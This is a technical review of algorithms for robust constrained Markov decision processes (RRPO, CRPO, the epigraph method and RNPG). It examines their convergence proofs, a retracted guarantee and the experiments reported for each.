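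The guarantees in the first version of the paper had no term in $c$. A discussion on OpenReview, a public peer-review website, revealed an error in the proof, and Ma and colleagues thank Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura for their comments there. The CRPO proof measures progress over the states that the optimal policy visits. In the robust problem, the relevant visits depend on the current policy's worst kernel, which can change between iterations. The original proof replaced these with visits under a fixed kernel, using an inequality that fails when an advantage is negative. The corrected proof bounds the error from this replacement, which adds the term in $c$ to both guarantees.

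This term can be very large. An uncertainty set must have a diameter of at least 0.2 to include a slip probability of 0.2 when the nominal moves are deterministic. With a diameter of 0.2 and $\gamma=0.99$, the term is 8,000 even if $\ell=1$, whereas no return can exceed 100 if rewards and utilities are between 0 and 1, as the proof assumes.

The theorem also does not show that RRPO is more robust than CRPO. Any policy that meets every floor in the worst case also meets them under the nominal kernel, so CRPO trained on that kernel finds a policy with at least as much nominal reward as any such policy, apart from its convergence error. When the kernel changes, the general deviation bound limits the loss in each return to $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)^2$. CRPO therefore has a guarantee of the same form, with a smaller term in $c$ whenever $\ell$ is greater than $\gamma/4$. Ma and colleagues also say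 that CRPO should have the same kind of bound.

The theorem's advantage is that RRPO needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the error set by $c$. The epigraph method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations but has no such remaining error. Each robust evaluation in RRPO may itself need $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, which would bring its total to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples.

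### Where CRPO failed after the dynamics changed

Evidence that RRPO is more robust than CRPO has to come from experiments. Ma and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on a 4-by-6 grid, with three random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering a brown block and −0.1 for any other move. Entering a block also returned it to the start. The agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it entered a block or tried to leave the grid, and its expected discounted cost had to stay below 0.2.

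Moves were deterministic in training, so the shortest route past the blocks was safe. In the test environment, each move had a 20% chance of a slip. If every possible slip from a step landed on a block, that one step would use up almost the entire cost limit. CRPO learned the shortest route, which risked breaking the limit in the test environment, while RRPO learned a longer route away from the blocks that stayed safe.

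The second experiment used Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The car received a reward of -1 for each step before it reached the goal and a cost of 1 for each step with a speed above 0.06, with a limit of 4 on the discounted cost. Under the nominal gravity of 0.0025, both RRPO and CRPO learned to reach the goal while keeping the cost within the limit. When the experimenters raised gravity to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO, whose policy did not control the speed as well. The paper shows these results in charts and does not give the final costs as numbers.

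RRPO's performance depended on the size of the uncertainty set. Ma and colleagues chose a radius of 0.0002 for Mountain Car by hand from five candidates between 0.00001 and 0.001. RRPO behaved like the non-robust algorithm when the radius was too small and produced an overly cautious policy when it was too large. Choosing the radius would be harder for an engineer who doesn't know how gravity might change.

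### Comparisons with other robust methods

A third experiment tested whether RRPO improves on methods that already use worst-case returns. Ma and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move quickly without using too much energy. They measured energy use as the squared size of the motor commands and set a threshold of 0.25. They ran each algorithm three times, for two million time steps per run.

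A robust policy gradient method without the constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the energy limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the robust primal-dual method. This does not show that the duality gap caused the difference, because the primal-dual method might have performed better if its multiplier had risen faster. The multiplier started at 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0003, so constraint violations would have to add up to 3,000 to raise it to 1.

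The energy limit is also hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues say that it applies to the value function, which at $\gamma=0.99$ would allow an average of only 0.0025 per step, whereas running all six of the runner's motors at full power uses 6. That is much stricter than the moderate constraint the paper describes, so the implementation may have scaled the energy differently.

In the last comparison, Ma and colleagues gave CRPO the same worst-case estimates as RRPO. The reward of CRPO's output policy varied much more than RRPO's because CRPO draws that policy at random. They present the experiment as evidence that RRPO reduces oscillations near the constraint, but it measured how much the final policy's reward varied, not oscillation during training. An engineer could get the same benefit by running robust CRPO and keeping the best policy that passed the constraint check.

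## Methods that minimise the largest violation

RRPO raises its reward threshold as training finds better policies. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes a target for the objective and looks for the policy whose largest violation is smallest, counting a missed target as a violation. A binary search then finds the best target that some policy can meet. The paper presented this method as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for the robust constrained problem, but an erratum has since retracted that guarantee.

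### How gradients conflict in the Lagrangian

Neither robust value iteration nor linear programming can optimise the robust Lagrangian, even for a fixed multiplier. Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient descent, the main remaining option, can also fail because the gradients of the objective and the constraint may conflict.

For example, suppose the warehouse has two junctions, A and B, and a one-way system that runs either clockwise or anticlockwise. The robot cannot detect which direction applies, and it must minimise its delay while keeping its steps in the forklift zone within a limit.

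If traffic runs clockwise, the robot reaches A first on 75% of shifts. The usual turn at A adds 2 minutes of delay. A new turn at A leads to B, where the usual turn adds 6 minutes and a second new turn adds none. On the other 25% of shifts, the robot goes directly to B. If traffic runs anticlockwise, A and B swap roles, and the turns add steps in the zone instead of minutes of delay.

Clockwise traffic is therefore the worst case for delay, and anticlockwise traffic is the worst case for the constraint:

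| New turn at A | New turn at B | Worst-case delay | Worst-case steps in zone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 0% | 3.30 | 2.85 | 6.15 |
| 0% | 10% | 2.85 | 3.30 | 6.15 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.11 | 3.11 | 6.21 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To reduce delay alone, the robot could change its turn at B and then its turn at A, and to reduce time in the zone alone, it could change the turn at A first. But with a multiplier of 1, every small change raises the sum, because it raises one quantity by twice as much as it lowers the other. Gradient descent that starts from the usual turns therefore stays there, even though the new turns would eliminate both the delay and the time in the zone.

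Kitamura and colleagues prove that such traps exist for every discount factor above zero, even with two kernels. The trapped policy's Lagrangian exceeds the minimum by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which is about 1.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. In some of these problems the multiplier is already optimal, so adjusting it would not help.

### A target for the objective

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph. The epigraph form of an optimisation problem moves the objective into the constraints by giving it a target. If $\bar J_0$ is the worst-case cost to minimise, $b_0$ is its target, and $\bar J_{C_i}$ is the worst-case return for constraint $i$, the largest violation is

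$$\Delta_{b_0}(\pi)=\max\big\{\bar J_0(\pi)-b_0,\ \bar J_{C_1}(\pi)-d_1,\ \dots,\ \bar J_{C_m}(\pi)-d_m\big\}.$$

A policy that meets the target and all the limits exists if and only if the minimum of $\Delta_{b_0}$ over policies is zero or less. The smallest $b_0$ for which this holds is the optimal value of the robust constrained problem. A looser target never increases the minimum, so a binary search can find this value without requiring strong duality.

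The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, has two loops. The outer loop proposes the midpoint of the remaining range as the target. The inner loop looks for the policy with the smallest $\Delta_{b_0}$ by repeating

$$\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\Pi(\pi_t-\alpha g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the largest term alone, under that term's own worst kernel, and the projection keeps the action probabilities valid. The inner loop returns the best policy it has visited. If that policy's largest violation is positive, the outer loop loosens the target, and otherwise it tightens it.

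### Four steps of the binary search

The machine that needs servicing, from the duality-gap example, is a useful test because its best policy does not optimise the Lagrangian for any multiplier. If the machine requests service with probability $x$, its worst-case reward is $16/(8+3x)$ and its worst-case utility is $2x/(8+x)$, with a floor of 0.1. For a reward target $R$, the inner loop minimises

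$$\max\Big\{R-\frac{16}{8+3x},\ 0.1-\frac{2x}{8+x}\Big\}.$$

As $x$ increases, the first term rises and the second falls, so the minimum is where they are equal. Starting from the range 1.5 to 2, the search runs as follows:

| Step | Target $R$ | Best $x$ | Largest violation | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.750 | 0.392 | 0.0065 | 1.500–1.750 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 0.556 | −0.0300 | 1.625–1.750 |
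| 3 | 1.688 | 0.472 | −0.0115 | 1.688–1.750 |
| 4 | 1.719 | 0.432 | −0.0024 | 1.719–1.750 |

The policy from the fourth step has a utility of 0.102 and earns 1.721, within 0.4% of the best feasible policy's 1.727. The search succeeds because the inner loop solves each problem exactly, which is easy with only one probability to adjust.

### The theorem and the erratum

The published theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. It assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state, and that separate routines can estimate each worst-case return and its gradient to an accuracy of order $\varepsilon^2$. The uncertainty set need not be rectangular, but it must be either finite or a compact set over which the policy gradient varies continuously with the kernel.

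Under these conditions, the inner loop was supposed to need a number of updates proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and the outer loop only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ targets. The final policy would then be within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective and exceed each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The constants were already impractical, since for a finite uncertainty set the computation included a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, or $10^{28}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

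The proof relied on a claim that $\Delta_{b_0}$ has no bad local minima. The intuition was that each update follows only one gradient, so it never adds two conflicting ones. This reasoning fails when two terms tie for the maximum. If one has slope 1 and the other has slope −1, each could be reduced on its own, but a step in either direction raises the maximum. The updates then alternate between the two gradients, which cancel over successive steps.

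The same thing happens at the two junctions. Suppose the limit on steps in the zone is 1 and the target for delay is also 1. With the usual turns, both terms are 2. A new turn at A raises the delay term, a new turn at B raises the zone term, and a small change at both junctions raises both terms. An inner loop that starts from the usual turns therefore stays near them and returns a violation of 2. The binary search then rejects a target that the new turns would meet easily. The inner loop would still get stuck if the robot had a small chance of starting anywhere else in the warehouse, as the theorem requires.

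The erratum refers to the 2026 work by Kitamura and colleagues on subgradient dominance, which gives a counterexample with two kernels. In this example, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while another achieves 0.1. If the step size is small enough, gradient descent that starts at the worse policy always stays within three times the step size of it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves that robust problems can have suboptimal local minima.

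A better proof cannot restore the general guarantee unless P = NP. The hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues applies to finding a near-optimal policy and even to deciding whether any policy meets all the robust constraints. The epigraph method had seemed to avoid the residual error that comes with RRPO's faster rate, but there is no longer a valid proof that it does.

### What remains of the guarantee

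The analysis of the outer loop still holds. If the inner loop comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest possible violation and the evaluation error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, then after $K$ targets the policy is within

$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{2^{-K}}{1-\gamma}$$

of the optimum, in both the objective and the constraints. The last term is about 0.1 after ten targets at $\gamma=0.99$. The difficulty is therefore confined to the inner loop.

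The 2026 paper gives two conditions under which the inner loop does work, provided that every state can be a starting state. Either condition has to hold for every policy:

- Only one transition kernel is worst for the policy, even if several cost functions tie.
- Among the models that are worst for the policy, one gives the highest expected cost for every state-action pair.

An ordinary CMDP has one kernel, so it meets the first condition, and the epigraph method keeps a guarantee of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ there. Unconstrained problems with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets meet the second. Robust constrained problems often meet neither, because the objective and the constraint can tie under different kernels. The binary search leads towards such ties, since the best policy usually meets its target and its tightest limit at the same time. Such a tie occurs at the machine's best policy, and the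 machine example avoids the trap only because it has a single probability to adjust.

### Replacing the search with a fixed scale

Ganguly and colleagues avoid the binary search by giving the objective a fixed scale $\lambda$ in place of a target:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{\bar J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_i\big[\bar J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big]\Big\}.$$

All costs lie between 0 and 1, so the first term is never negative. When $\lambda$ is large, any substantial violation exceeds the scaled objective, and the algorithm reduces the violation. Once all violations are small enough, it reduces the objective. Although $\lambda$ usually denotes a multiplier, here the designer sets it once and it stays fixed during training.

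With $\lambda=2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$, the solution violates the constraints by at most $\varepsilon$, and its objective is at least as good as the best feasible policy's. But some violation is normal, because the solution balances it against the scaled objective. For the machine, the objective to minimise can be the lost reward, 2 minus the worst-case reward. With $\lambda=50$, the solution requests service with probability 0.398. Its reward is 1.740, but its utility is 0.095, about 5% below the floor. Raising the training floor to 0.106 would correct this.

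At each iteration, the robust natural policy gradient (RNPG) algorithm evaluates all the worst-case returns and selects the largest term. It then takes CRPO's cost step on that term, using action-values under the term's own worst kernel. It returns the policy whose largest term is smallest. Unlike CRPO, RNPG always corrects the largest violation and uses the scaled objective as its tolerance instead of a fixed $\tau$.

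### Two theorems and their conditions

The first theorem shows that RNPG finds a policy that violates no constraint and has an objective within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, in a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The theorem requires the optimal policy itself to meet every constraint with a known margin $\xi$, which the algorithm adds to each violation during training.

This condition is much stronger than Slater's, which only requires some policy to have a margin. If the optimal policy has a margin, small changes to it violate no constraint, so it is also a local optimum of the unconstrained problem. For an $(s,a)$-rectangular set in which every state can be a starting state, the results of Kitamura and colleagues imply that any such local optimum is global. In that setting, the theorem therefore covers only problems whose constraints do not reduce the best achievable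 objective. It does not cover the machine, whose best policy meets the floor exactly.

The second theorem covers the case without the margin. RNPG then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ iterations, the same order claimed for the epigraph method, and the final policy may violate the constraints by up to $\varepsilon$.

Both theorems also restrict the uncertainty set. For some $\beta<1$, every kernel $P$ in the set must satisfy

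$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel. No transition can therefore become more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in training. At $\gamma=0.99$, a skid probability of 0.10 could rise to just under 0.101, and an accident that never happens in the simulator could not happen at all. This rules out most of the changes that robust training is meant to cover.

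The proof in the May 2025 version also has a gap. It shows that one policy has a higher expected cost than another on average over the starting states, then assumes the same is true from every state. A policy can be worse on average and still better from some states, so both theorems need a further argument. The hardness result doesn't refute them outright, because the restriction on the kernels may exclude the hard cases.

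### Measured computation times

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with the epigraph method on two small problems. In one, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the island with the highest reward is also the most dangerous. The other is a Garnet problem, a randomly generated MDP, with 15 states and 20 actions. At a discount factor of 0.99, the times were:

| Problem | RNPG | Epigraph method | Ratio |
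|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 49 s | 229 s | 4.7 |
| Garnet | 78 s | 516 s | 6.6 |

The paper also claims that RNPG is at least four times faster than the epigraph method at $\gamma=0.9$ and six times faster at $\gamma=0.995$. Both figures compare the epigraph method's time at the stated discount factor with RNPG's time at $\gamma=0.99$, so they don't measure the speedup at equal discount factors.

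Ganguly and colleagues attribute most of the saving to avoiding the binary search. But both methods made 1,000 policy updates, with the epigraph method using 100 for each of ten targets, so the ratios measure only the time per update. Removing the search should also reduce the number of updates needed for a given accuracy, but this experiment does not test that.

The short inner loops also put the epigraph method at a disadvantage. Its original experiments used 1,000 or 10,000 updates per target. With only 100, the inner loop may stop far from the smallest violation, and the outer loop then moves the target in the wrong direction.

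### Violations in the worst case

In the river problem, the worst-case cost had to stay below 42, and only RNPG met this limit. The epigraph method earned the most reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and a version of RNPG with projected gradient steps exceeded it slightly. In the Garnet problem, all three methods met the constraint, and RNPG earned the most reward.

Ganguly and colleagues ran RNPG with $\lambda=50$ in every problem, although the first theorem requires at least 200 at $\gamma=0.99$. They say that $\lambda$ does not need tuning for each problem, but they chose 50 because it gave a feasible policy in all of them. In the river problem, lower values gave more reward and higher cost. The runs assumed no margin, so they are closer to the setting of the second theorem.

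The original tests of the epigraph method were smaller but had five constraints each. Kitamura and colleagues generated problems at random and ran each algorithm with ten seeds. One set of tests had five possible kernels, seven states and four actions, and another had a KL uncertainty set, five states and three actions. The epigraph method quickly found a feasible policy with a low objective cost in every setting. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the KL set, and averaging its policies failed with the five kernels. These results, which the erratum does not affect, suggest that the traps are not common in small random problems.

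Both papers show worst-case violations as curves without final values, so the size of the violations is hard to compare. It is also unclear how far the worst kernel tested for RNPG was from the nominal one, because the printed evaluation routine is inconsistent. It multiplies by a "smoothing factor" in one place and puts the factor inside an exponential in another, and it doesn't rescale the result to a probability distribution in either place.

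| | Epigraph method | RNPG |
|---|---|---|
| Violation allowed by the theorem | Up to $\varepsilon$ | None with a known margin $\xi$, otherwise up to $\varepsilon$ |
| Claimed iterations | $\varepsilon^{-4}$, now retracted | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with the margin, $\varepsilon^{-4}$ without |
| Robust evaluation | Required for every cost | Required for every cost |
| States and actions | Finite | Finite |
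| Size of the tests described | 5 or 7 states | 6 or 15 states |

Both methods depend on the robust evaluation routine. Ganguly and colleagues argue that noise is worse for a binary search, because one wrong answer can discard the half of the range that contains the optimum. The formula for the outer loop shows that a small, bounded error does little harm. An occasional large error, however, could do permanent harm. RNPG evaluates every policy afresh, so it can recover from a bad estimate during training, although noise can still make it return the wrong policy.

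### Continuous tasks and other extensions

Deep reinforcement learning has used the epigraph form for continuous control. Kitamura and colleagues cite 2023 work by Oswin So and Chuchu Fan on stabilising a system under constraints, and a 2024 study of reaching a goal while avoiding danger. Both methods did well in experiments, but neither had a proof of convergence to the best policy or included an uncertainty set of kernels. A robust version would need a neural network to estimate worst-case values, and the errors in those estimates are difficult to bound.

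A single-loop version that adjusts the target and the policy together would need less computation. The obvious way to build one is to attach a multiplier to the condition $\Delta_{b_0}\le0$. However, Kitamura and colleagues could not establish strong duality for the resulting problem, so this design brings back the difficulty that the epigraph form was meant to avoid.

Another option is to add a fixed penalty on the worst-case violation, as P3O does for a single kernel. According to Kitamura and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by Arnob Ghosh shows that a large enough penalty can give a near-optimal robust policy. But the analysis assumes a procedure that can minimise the penalised objective, and conflicting gradients can make that minimisation just as hard.
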